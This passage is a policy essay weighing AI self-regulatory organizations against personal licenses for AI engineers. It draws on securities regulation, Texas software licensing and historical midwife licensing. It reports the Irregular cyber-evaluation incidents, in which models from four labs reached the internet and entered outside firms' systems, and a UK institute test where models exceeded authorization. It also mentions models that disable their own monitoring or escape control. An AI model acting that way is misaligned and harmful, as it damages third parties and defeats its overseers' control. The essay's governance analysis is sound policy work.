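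Thomas replies that a small membership also makes the companies easier to watch. Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers, whereas every frontier developer is already famous. Thomas adds that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would move some of that lobbying into a formal process with public comments. He also expects rivals to want each other inspected.

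That last argument works better for some rules than others. If one company stores its models carelessly, its competitors will support a security rule that costs them nothing extra. But a rule requiring another month of testing would delay every member's releases, and they might all prefer a shorter period. Independent board members and the supervisor would have to insist on the extra month without much help from the industry.

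Critics on the left want the government to keep the main role. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that SROs can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published both Steele's article and Wilkins's *Fear Itself* (2026), which argues for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Thomas could accept much of this, since the supervisor in his proposal would have the last word on rules and could punish developers directly. He and Steele would probably disagree more about how much of the daily work an industry body should do.

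Choosing which risks the SRO covers is another form of influence. Thomas's SRO would deal with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and major cyberattacks, and Google's FARO would have a similar focus. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public won't trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments. A body that covered all these subjects would be slower and need many more experts, so Thomas has a reasonable case for starting with catastrophes, provided other regulators deal with the rest.

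### Would it enforce its rules?

FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to spend what compliance requires. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but its count relied on public records.

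The same problem could easily arise in AI. A $5 million fine would hardly trouble a developer that earned more than that in an hour of a successful release. Thomas's main answer is that the supervisor could act directly against a developer and penalize the SRO for neglecting its duty. This is an advantage over a voluntary body. But a supervisor can fail too, as the SEC did when it missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings.

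### From self-regulation to government control

Cato objects that a supervised SRO tends to turn into an ordinary government program, and cites the history of American securities regulation as evidence. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges run much of their own affairs, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never used.

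Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the industry's rules and penalties. Hoefer points out that brokers generally did not have to join an SRO until 1983. The body that AI proposals now copy therefore took about half a century to develop, during which membership became more compulsory and government control increased.

The process may be continuing. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a securities trading database that FINRA and the stock exchanges run together. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC blamed its awkward structure of 29 joint owners, and that costs had reached nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts. The proposal fits Cato's account, although it applies to one system and not to self-regulation in general.

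Cato thinks some of this control was justified, because an SRO that can expel a firm can put it out of business. Constitutional limits are another reason for closer supervision, and Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that even FINRA is unconstitutional. But each new review and appeal slows the SRO, and speed was one of the main reasons for having it.

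Cato instead proposes smaller private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would set standards and test models, and the government would keep the power to block a release or impose penalties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set minimum requirements for all the bodies.

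A general-purpose model can write code and answer questions about viruses, so its developer might need to satisfy several oversight bodies before one release. Some faults would not clearly fall under any of them. For example, a model that switches off its own monitoring is dangerous in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory, so somebody would have to be responsible for that fault wherever it appeared.

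Thomas could answer Cato that an SRO would keep some of its benefits under closer control. Even if the government supervisor in his design reviewed every major rule, the SRO could still pay high salaries and borrow engineers from its members. His design starts with roughly what securities regulation ended up with, a strong supervisor and compulsory membership. Cato would call that government administration under a different name, but if it produced good tests and honest inspections, the delay would be a bigger problem than the name.

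### Direct government control of companies

Two plans from October 2026 would leave out the SRO. Anthropic's draft bill would give the Commerce Department a limited power to stop dangerous models, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on Politico's reporting. The department would have to show an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only a federal court in Washington could order the halt.

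Independent evaluators, possibly paid by AI companies, would examine the models under the department's supervision. The bill would not have helped in the hospital case, since nine days of lost test results fall far below the threshold. It might work for a model that was about to cause a disaster, if officials could persuade a judge in time. Anthropic said the bill followed the framework it had promoted since June, and called the proposals "sensible policies".

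Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants much broader control. Under the framework she released on 1 October, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. The charter, a company license, would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

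Jayapal would also put pressure on individuals without licensing them, by requiring executives to certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement could go to prison, a heavier penalty than losing a license. But the executive in the hospital case would not have committed perjury, because she sincerely believed a two-page summary. A licensing body could still have disciplined her for not reading the full results.

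Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill that, according to Crowell & Moring, would impose criminal penalties on individual employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards. An engineer who removed a safeguard on her manager's orders could then be prosecuted, even though she needed no license to work on it.

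## What are the arguments for and against replacing industry bodies with personal licenses?

Khanna would punish engineers for obeying dangerous orders, whereas supporters of personal licenses want engineers to be able to refuse such orders and keep their jobs. Some of the supporters' arguments support the idea that licenses could replace an industry body, but others support only adding licenses to one.

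Under full replacement, a government would license the people who build AI models, and no industry body would write rules for the companies, inspect them or fine them. Congress would create a licensing board and drop the idea of an SRO like Thomas's. Even Sharma, the leading advocate of personal licenses, doesn't go quite this far. She thinks regulation and lawsuits are necessary but insufficient, but she opposes licensing companies or models instead of engineers.

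### Grounds to refuse an order

Sharma argued in 2023 that AI companies reward engineers for building new things fast, and that safety work slows them down. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing before a release can offer only her own opinion. If she held a license, she could say that she might lose the right to work if she obeyed her manager. Sharma compares her to a doctor whose hospital wants him to see twice as many patients a day. He can refuse if the extra work would make his care negligent, and the hospital has reason to listen because it could be sued too. An SRO's rules give an employee less protection, because they bind the company, and her manager can claim to speak for it.

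One objection to personal licenses is that a manager can get around an engineer's refusal to approve a release by asking another engineer. A company with 40 licensed engineers needs only one who will sign. This is less of a problem where the profession has a clear rule. If the licensing board forbids the release of medical models that haven't been tested on rural patients, any of the 40 would risk their license by approving one. But competent engineers could disagree about whether four unexplained failures in 200 runs should block a release, so the manager could probably find one willing to sign. The board could make this harder by requiring the company to show each new signer any earlier refusal. If the model then did harm, the engineer who approved it could not claim not to have known about the refusal.

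The threat also depends on the board's willingness to punish people. Sharma reports that the public often sees professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". If engineers came to see their board that way, a manager could easily find one willing to sign.

### A duty that follows the engineer

Personal licenses could reach small firms that an industry body for frontier developers would miss. Suppose an engineer leaves a large developer for a six-person start-up whose models are too small to bring it under Thomas's SRO. The SRO would not examine the start-up, but her license would still require her to test the product and record her decisions, and any earlier suspension would follow her there.

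But her new employer would control the computing power and the deadlines. Repeating a test 2,000 times might tie up processors the company wants for training its next model, and her license would not entitle her to use them.

Sharma considered a similar objection in 2023, that AI development begins with the priorities of company boards and executives. She replied that they don't know what is technically feasible or how long it takes, so they depend on their engineers. Similarly, a hospital's administrators set its budget, but they can't cut it so far that its doctors have to commit malpractice.

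Licensing would probably give engineers a veto, but a veto is a clumsy way to obtain computing time for safety tests. An engineer could refuse to approve an untested model, but she couldn't make the company test it, and the company might wait until she gave in or left. A self-regulatory organization could require every member to reserve some of its computing power for safety tests, and could fine a member that used it for something else.

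### Who writes the rules

If personal licenses fully replaced industry bodies, companies would no longer write the rules that bind them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Sharma saw this as a sign that voluntary self-governance has limits, because a company is unlikely to choose safety over a competitive advantage.

A professional board would consist of individuals instead of company delegates, and it could make rules that companies disliked. The American Medical Association, for example, condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge from colleagues for personal gain. Sharma wants AI engineers to likewise condemn withholding information about serious risks and promising precautions, even when their employers call it a trade secret.

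But a board of practitioners can be captured too. Sharma herself describes how professionals have weakened the standards that courts apply to them, failed to punish one another, and kept newcomers out. Some entry rules are hard to explain as safety measures. For example, American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

An AI board would also struggle to find members without ties to developers. In 2011, about twice as many new AI PhDs went into universities as into industry, according to figures that Sharma cites. By 2021, more than twice as many went into industry as into universities. An engineer on the board might hope for a job at the company whose staff she was judging.

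The two kinds of capture would probably do different damage. Companies that controlled an SRO would want cheap tests and early releases. Engineers who controlled a licensing board would benefit from a difficult entrance exam, which would keep their pay high, and from lenient discipline. Sharma's lay members and separate enforcement agency resemble the independent majority and government supervisor in Thomas's SRO. The danger of capture is therefore more a reason to design either body carefully than to prefer one of them.

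### Sharma's case against company licenses

Sharma argues that company licenses would strengthen the largest AI companies. Compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones, and engineers who wanted to build advanced AI would have to work for a company that could afford those costs. Talent would then gather in a few firms whose decisions, in her view, don't put the public first. She notes that the AI industry has supported a new agency to license AI systems, and suspects this support is partly self-interested.

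A personal license would belong to the engineer, who could leave a large developer, start a company and show the license to investors and customers. Sharma expects this to increase competition.

Her argument also applies to a supervised SRO, because compulsory membership works much like a company license. Thomas would give start-ups votes on the SRO's rules to protect them, but they would still have to pay for compliance. The argument applies much less to a voluntary body such as the Frontier Model Forum, since a start-up can operate without joining it.

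Personal licenses could favor the firms that pay most if license holders are scarce. Suppose the board licenses 2,000 engineers in its first three years, and five large developers want to hire 1,900 of them. A start-up that needs two licensed engineers would have to outbid those developers. An engineer would be free to leave a large firm, but the shortage would give her a strong financial reason to stay.

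The board could reduce this problem by issuing several tiers of license or requiring one only for the person who approves a release, but it couldn't do much about the price of computing. Sharma cites estimates that training an AI system cost about $4 million at the time and might cost as much as $500 million within ten years. Her argument is therefore more convincing for a small company that adapts an existing model for hospitals than for one that hopes to train a frontier model. The company serving hospitals mainly needs skilled people and its customers' trust, and a license could help with both.

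### Is there enough agreed practice to examine?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who has watched the debate over licensing software engineers for years, sees the appeal of Sharma's proposal but doubts that it is feasible. His short post on it, *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024), gives no detailed reasons, though readers suggested several in the comments.

A common objection to licensing is that building AI is an art, with no settled safe practices for an exam to cover. Sharma answers that doctors and lawyers describe their work similarly, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

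Sharma's best evidence that some practices are plainly bad comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review covered 731 of these tools and found only five that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. Sharma attributes the failures to bad data, weak methods and basic errors in training and testing. An exam could test whether candidates recognize errors like these, because statisticians already agree that they are errors.

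A licensing exam would be less useful for frontier models. There is no agreed method for showing that a model with access to software tools will behave safely in a hospital, for example, so an examiner couldn't mark answers on that question right or wrong. An exam could usefully test whether candidates know the main methods and their weaknesses, but passing it wouldn't show that they could judge whether a model should be released.

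Sharma answers this objection by claiming that licensing makes standards mature. A board that hears complaints has to state what competent engineers do, and engineers who fear malpractice suits want written guidance to follow. The board's guidelines would also oblige engineers to share information across companies, which would provide better evidence for the next version of the guidelines.

This process seems plausible, although the first license holders would be judged by the crudest rules. It also doesn't depend on licensing individuals, because the supervisor in Thomas's SRO could use deadlines to push companies just as firmly to agree on standards. Sharma's claim therefore supports requiring someone to write enforceable standards more than it supports an exam for engineers.

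### Can a license keep up with the technology?

One of Schneier's readers argued that licensing suits fields that change slowly, because in a fast-changing field the exam will test skills that people no longer use. Sharma thinks legislation has a worse version of this problem. A law can require developers to look for dangerous behavior in a model, but it can't easily distinguish a thorough search from a superficial one, and the best methods will change. She would leave those details to practitioners, who read the research as it appears.

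A licensing board could keep its exam fairly general and put technical advice in guidelines that it revised several times a year, but it would still have to make sure that thousands of engineers had read each revision. An SRO with a dozen member companies could send them a new testing procedure and inspect them a month later, so it has an advantage for urgent technical changes. The speed of revision hardly matters for lasting duties, such as honest record-keeping.

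### Developers abroad and volunteers

A developer could avoid a national licensing law by training its next model in another country. Another reader of Schneier's blog argued that if AI might cause human extinction, a license in one country would do little while other countries required none. To move, a developer would need staff, electricity and enormous data centers in the new country, though a large company may already have offices there.

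A government could require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in its territory, wherever the developer trained it. That would work fairly well for a company that wanted American customers. But officials would need power over the company to stop an unapproved sale, so personal licenses alone would not be enough. The rule also would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only in its foreign offices.

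Open-source contributors are even harder to reach. Sharma exempts them, and a board that wanted to include them would have to identify volunteers in many countries, some of whom publish under false names. The usual reply is to regulate the businesses that use their models. Under licensing, a hospital might need a licensed engineer to approve an open-source model before installing it. Under Thomas's proposal, the hospital would have to check his SRO's list. Neither requirement would stop a criminal from downloading the model, so this objection applies about equally to licensing and self-regulation.

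### The Irregular evaluations

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, ran tests in 2026 for Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to measure how well their models could hack. It left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and models from all four developers entered the systems of outside organizations. Irregular says all the incidents had the same cause. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) describes them as a supplier management problem rather than four companies losing control of their models.

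Irregular configured the tests, but it is less clear who approved the configuration. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, but *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Neither article names anyone whose job was to check that the environment was isolated.

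Google's test took place in May, and Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google says it notified the affected companies and the authorities, but it made no public statement until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because the incidents had caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

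#### Before the tests

A licensed approver might have found the open connection in a few minutes by trying to load an outside website from one of the test machines. A professional guideline could have required her to do that and record the result. But Sharma leaves open whether testing a model counts as AI engineering, and an American board would have had little power over an engineer working in Tel Aviv. The board could have licensed the employee at Meta or Google who agreed to the test, but that employee would have needed her employer to insist on access to Irregular's machines.

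An SRO rule would have addressed the reported cause better than personal licenses, since the confusion arose between organizations. The rule could have required each developer and its contractor to sign a protocol stating who would check the connection, and barred members from using a contractor that refused. The threat of a company penalty would have given Meta and Google a reason to ask Irregular more questions, but without a written protocol it would have worked only if they had anticipated this kind of mistake.

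#### During the tests

No individual could have watched all of these tests. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find its incidents. Stopping a test in time requires automatic monitoring and agreement on what should trigger a halt.

The UK AI Security Institute had such monitoring in a separate evaluation in July, in which models also exceeded what the institute had authorized. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the institute detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. In Google's case, about two months passed between the test and Irregular's warning. The comparison is rough, because Irregular may have noticed the problem some time before it told Google.

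An SRO could have required every contractor to have monitoring like the institute's. A licensed engineer could have refused to start a test without it, and could have stopped the test when an alarm sounded, if her employer had given her the authority. A flat fine would have made no difference at this stage, but one that rose each day a breach went unnoticed would at least have made monitoring worth paying for.

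#### After the tests

Under a licensing system, an engineer at Google might have had a duty to report the incidents in late July to the licensing board. The board could have investigated whoever approved the test and, if that person had been careless, barred them from doing the same work at another company. But it might have struggled to decide which person at which company was at fault, and a confidential investigation would not have warned anyone else.

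On 7 August, about a week after Google learned of the problem, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could have required a report within 72 hours, passed it to every member and demanded a list of affected clients. It could also have decided whether to disclose a breach without apparent harm, instead of leaving that decision to Google.

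A fine for late reporting would have given Google a direct reason to report sooner. The fine for hiding a mistake would need to be larger than the fine for the mistake itself. If a developer were fined $2 million for an accidental breach and only $100,000 for hiding it, its lawyers might well advise it to keep quiet.

OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, stop conditions and incident reports, and Irregular promised a paper on best practices. These responses could prevent a repeat, but each company can decide how much to do.

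In October, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) jointly published a set of practices, which are also voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to work with independent outside auditors and to tell affected parties, the government and the public about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI.) Senior leaders should also be satisfied that the risks are acceptable before a test starts or resumes, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

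A licensing board could test approvers on these practices, and an SRO could require companies to follow them. Neither step would necessarily help the organizations whose systems the models entered very much. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company similarly argues that the agencies wrote their advice for developers and neglected outsiders. His company sells security services to such outsiders, but the agencies' document does say that it is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents.

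### Full replacement or both?

In the Irregular case, replacing industry bodies entirely with personal licenses would have left each developer's licensed staff to deal separately with the same contractor. If an engineer at Meta had found the open connection, she could have protected Meta's test without Google hearing about it, unless her licensing board also ran a warning system for companies. If a board took on enough functions like this, it would start to become the industry regulator it was meant to replace.

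A government could instead use both an SRO and personal licenses. The SRO would write the protocol for outside tests, and a licensed employee at each developer would have to sign it. That employee would still have grounds to refuse an unsafe instruction, and would still have the same duty after moving to another employer. This would not satisfy people who object to companies having any vote on their own rules, or who share Sharma's worry about the cost of compulsory membership, since a start-up would have to pay for both membership and licensed staff.

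Combining personal licenses with a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could also make it unclear who is responsible for an accident. The engineer could say she followed the SRO's protocol, and the company could say it relied on her signature.

The two sets of rules might also conflict. Suppose the SRO allows a release after 14 days of testing without a serious fault, but a licensed engineer then refuses to approve the model because of four unexplained failures. If the company can overrule her by citing the SRO's rule, her license gives her little protection. If her refusal is final, one unusually cautious engineer could hold up a release that other companies would be free to make. The law would have to specify who decides. It could, for example, refer the dispute to the SRO's government supervisor, keep the model off the market in the meantime, and require an answer within ten days.

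## Does licensing individuals make their work safer?

Giving a licensed engineer the final decision makes sense only if licensed people do safer work than unlicensed ones. The evidence is mixed. Early licensing laws for American midwives probably saved lives, but later studies of dentists and nurses mostly found that stricter rules made no difference to patients' health. Texas has licensed software engineers, the occupation closest to AI developers, since 1998, but too few people got the license to tell whether it makes their work safer.

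### Software engineers in Texas

Since 1937, Texas has required a professional engineer's license to use "engineer" as a professional title. In June 1998, the state's Board of Professional Engineers added software engineering to the specialties it licensed. Forty-four software engineers held a current license by May 2002, according to a member of the board's advisory committee writing in the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine, Communications of the ACM. Their employers included IBM, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force.

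Engineers normally take two exams to get a license, but none existed for software. Texas let people skip both if they had at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, and enough endorsements from licensed engineers. The committee member had met about three-quarters of the license holders and thought well of them. But a rule that requires long experience and several endorsements will mostly select people who were already good, so his impression doesn't show that the license improved anyone's work.

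The license also did not cover most of the dangerous work. Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* pointed out that the scheme applied to consultants but not to employees of companies that produced safety-critical systems. A staff programmer at a company that made radiation-therapy machines needed no license, while a consultant who designed a shop's accounting system might. Nearly every state has a similar exemption for engineers who work in industry. Sharma's plan avoids this gap because it covers employees. If a state instead extended its existing engineering license to AI, as the National Society of Professional Engineers would like, most frontier developers' staff would be exempt unless legislators changed the law.

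### The ACM's objections

The Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, to help it write criteria for a software exam. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective. In June 2000 the ACM also withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee's work had become too closely associated with licensing (ACM, 2002).

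When an ACM panel asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, they answered, "To assure the public safety." The panel's members agreed that no license could do that, because nobody knew how to identify people who would never write a dangerous program. But medical exams don't identify doctors who will never harm a patient either, and a license could be worthwhile if it only reduced harmful mistakes.

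A later ACM task force on safety-critical software unanimously rejected licensing, for better reasons. Its members included Helen Nissenbaum, who had applied the problem of many hands to computing. The task force's two chairs explained in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the general engineering exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and that studying these would take time away from more relevant subjects. Candidates had challenged subjective marks in court, so the examiners now used only multiple-choice questions, which could hardly test judgment about safety. The examiners also set the pass mark at minimal competence, and the chairs thought nobody would accept a license that excluded many people during a shortage of programmers.

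A new federal board for AI could leave thermodynamics out of its exam, but the other problems would be harder to avoid. A candidate who failed an essay question on whether to release a model could sue, and frontier developers would complain if half of their applicants failed. The task force also noted that the examiners typically took three years to update an exam.

Some members of the original panel had hoped, as Sharma does now, that licensing would help the field mature. The ACM's council thought the possible harm outweighed any good. The Texas experience can't settle that disagreement, because 44 people are too few to change a profession. The ACM also had an interest in the outcome, since its members would have paid the license fees and faced malpractice suits. The ACM suspected the engineering bodies of wanting fees from a growing field.

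### An exam with 81 candidates

In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante forecast that at least ten states would require licenses for certain software engineers by 2013, and that all states probably would within a few years. NSPE helped develop a national exam with the Texas board and two IEEE bodies, according to its *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered this exam in 2013. Over five sittings it attracted 81 candidates, about 16 each time. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In January 2018 its exam committee recommended dropping the software exam. The board agreed the next month, and NCEES last gave the exam in April 2019.

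IEEE-USA InSight attributes the low numbers partly to the general engineering exam, which candidates had to pass first and which covered subjects many competent software engineers had not studied. The exemption for employees probably mattered at least as much. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had a professional license, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often need one because states require a licensed engineer to authorize designs for roads and public buildings. Most programmers would have gained little from a license beyond a credential to list on their résumés. A later contributor to Communications of the ACM said that some people who object to licensing probably wouldn't need a license.

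People still propose credentials for programmers. In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Warden (2026) proposes voluntary accreditation for senior engineers, possibly run by the ACM, and hopes it would gain influence as a mark of excellence. But the ACM's task force had found that people largely ignored earlier voluntary certificates for programmers. Warden's other suggestion looks more promising. He wants every software project to have one owner, usually the technical lead, who can veto decisions that affect safety. This owner would be much like the responsible person in earlier examples, and a company could appoint one without waiting for an exam.

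### Alberta's dispute over a job title

The Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), which licenses engineers in the Canadian province, sued the software company Jobber in December 2021 over its use of the title "software engineer" in job advertisements. Jobber's chief executive said the company might leave the province, according to The Logic's *Alberta to exempt software engineers from regulatory oversight ending long standing conflict*.

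In November 2023 a judge refused to stop Jobber and Getty Images from using the title "software engineer". Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation* reports that he found technology employees who use it are not practicing engineering. A month later, the province changed the law to exempt the title.

APEGA appealed anyway because it feared the ruling would let unlicensed people use the word "engineer" more widely, which it argued would harm public safety (APEGA, 2023). The government thought the title "software engineer" had no effect on safety, according to iNFOnews' *Engineers Canada wants Alberta to reconsider change to rules around 'engineer' title*. The appeal court dismissed the case as moot in 2024. APEGA (2024) was satisfied because the court had also made clear that only "software engineer" was exempt.

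The government had the better argument about safety. If APEGA had won, Jobber could have advertised for "software developers" and hired the same people to write the same code.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

The strongest evidence that licenses can save lives comes from American midwives in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,296 annual state records from 1900 to 1940. In that period 22 states began requiring midwives to have a license, and the records covered 18 of them both before and after the change. The paper compared changes in maternal deaths in those states with changes elsewhere over the same years.

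Licensing midwives reduced the maternal death rate, which averaged about 650 per 100,000 live births, by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the laws affected only their patients, deaths among those women fell by roughly 18%.

Better hygiene in general could have produced the same result. To check, the researchers looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. The licensing laws had no measurable effect on either. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall before the laws took effect, and there was no sign that people were disguising them as deaths from other causes. Records from 539 towns and cities showed a similar drop of 6.7%.

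The requirements for a license were often low. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get one after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. The data don't show better results in states that required an exam. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school may have done better, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

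Basic instruction was probably enough because it dealt with what was killing the patients. Childbed fever, an infection, caused 38% of the maternal deaths in the data. Midwives learned to keep clean, to avoid using forceps and to call a doctor when a birth went wrong.

Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. Doctors may have attended more difficult births, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Licensing didn't prevent this, because using forceps was routine among licensed doctors. An AI license could have the same weakness if the profession's usual methods were dangerous.

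Anderson and colleagues also review research on stricter rules for people who already need a license. Kleiner and Kudrle found in 2000 that US Air Force recruits from states with strict rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, though the rules appeared to raise the price of basic treatment. Restrictions on what nurse practitioners could prescribe had no measurable effect on infant deaths. The gains from licensing may come mostly from the first, basic requirements, which AI developers in most countries don't yet face.

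### Wages, jobs and satisfied customers

Economists have more often studied the economic costs of licensing. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used a national household survey that has asked people about their licenses since 2015. States differ in which occupations they license. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but neighboring Wisconsin doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas used these differences to compare wages and employment across occupations and states, while allowing for general differences between states and between occupations.

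They estimate that when a state licenses everyone in an occupation rather than no one, wages rise by 15% and employment falls by 29%. Customers value the licensed work more, but that offsets only 80% of the increase in prices. Higher wages cover only about 60% of workers' costs for the extra training. Altogether, the value that workers and customers get from the occupation falls by about 12%, and workers bear most of the loss.

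These results come from occupations that some states license and others don't, and Kleiner and Soltas warn that they can't be applied to doctors or lawyers. When they extrapolate to occupations that every state licenses, they find that licensing raises what customers will pay by 50%, enough to justify licensing. For occupations that no state licenses, they find no average effect on what customers will pay. AI engineering formally belongs in that last group, but this may not predict the effect of licensing it, since midwifery was also in the group until Illinois began licensing it in 1877.

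A more serious limitation for AI is that the study measures the benefit of a license by what customers will pay, and assumes that bad work harms nobody but the customer. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for construction, where a falling beam can hit a passerby.

Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied an online platform for hiring home-repair workers in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020). Customers paid more attention to prices and reviews than to whether the platform showed that a worker had a license. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. However, reviews are a poor measure of safety, because a homeowner can notice a crooked shelf but not a cable behind the wall that will overheat in six years.

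### When does a license help?

These studies' findings are more compatible than they seem because they cover different kinds of work. Midwives' training dealt directly with infection, the leading cause of death, while the general engineering exam tested programmers on fluid mechanics. An AI exam would likewise help most in preventing well-understood errors, such as those in the failed COVID-19 tools.

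A license is also more useful when customers can't easily judge the work themselves. A pregnant woman in 1910 couldn't see the bacteria on a midwife's hands, so she could learn something from a license that was hard to find out otherwise. Someone hiring a painter can read reviews. A hospital buying an AI model is somewhere in between, because its staff will soon notice if the model is slow, but they may use it for months before they encounter a fault that appears in 2% of runs.

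Enforcement also matters. Licensing midwives had its clearest effect in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly. New York City required midwives to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection "at all times", so an inspector could find dirty instruments before anyone died. Oklahoma, by contrast, required people who taught engineering design to have a license, but the ACM's task force found that the state had not enforced the rule. An AI board that relied on an entrance exam and waited for complaints would lose much of the benefit of inspection.

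### How much could an exam achieve?

Suppose that 1,000 developers cause 100 incidents a year. Fifty of them are careless and cause half of the incidents, or one each per year. The other 950 are careful and cause the other half, or about one each every 19 years. The government introduces an exam that fails 60% of the careless developers and 10% of the careful ones.

| | Careless developers | Careful developers | Total |
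|---|---|---|---|
| Developers before the exam | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Incidents a year before the exam | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Developers who fail | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Developers who remain | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Incidents if the failed developers' work is left undone | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Incidents once the others take over that work | 23 | 51 | 74 |

The remaining 875 developers each have to do about 14% more work (1,000 divided by 875), which raises the number of incidents from 65 to about 74. The exam has still prevented about a quarter of the original incidents. It has also excluded 95 careful people, three-quarters of those who failed, and some of them might be very good developers. Educators writing about Texas in Communications of the ACM feared that licensing would stop most of the leading software researchers from advising companies, and so make software worse.

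If the exam can't detect carelessness, it fails both groups at the same rate. With a failure rate of 10%, it excludes five careless developers and the same 95 careful ones. The remaining 900 would cause 90 incidents at their old workload, but they also take on the excluded developers' work, which brings the total back to 100. If the exam mainly tests formal education, and so fails 20% of the careful developers but only 10% of the careless ones, incidents rise to about 106.

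A board could instead skip the exam and suspend anyone who caused two incidents in a year. If incidents happen at random and the board can trace each one to a developer, it would suspend about 13 careless developers and one careful one in the first year. Incidents would fall by about 12% once the others took over the work. That is roughly half the reduction from the good exam, but one careful developer would lose a job instead of 95, and the board could repeat the process every year.

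### What could carry over to AI?

The midwives' experience suggests that AI developers could benefit from a short course in known precautions, followed by inspections. The course could teach them to check that a test environment has no internet connection, to log what a model does, and never to let the model turn off the logging. Developers could learn these precautions in a few days, and an inspector could check that they were followed without understanding why a model behaves as it does.

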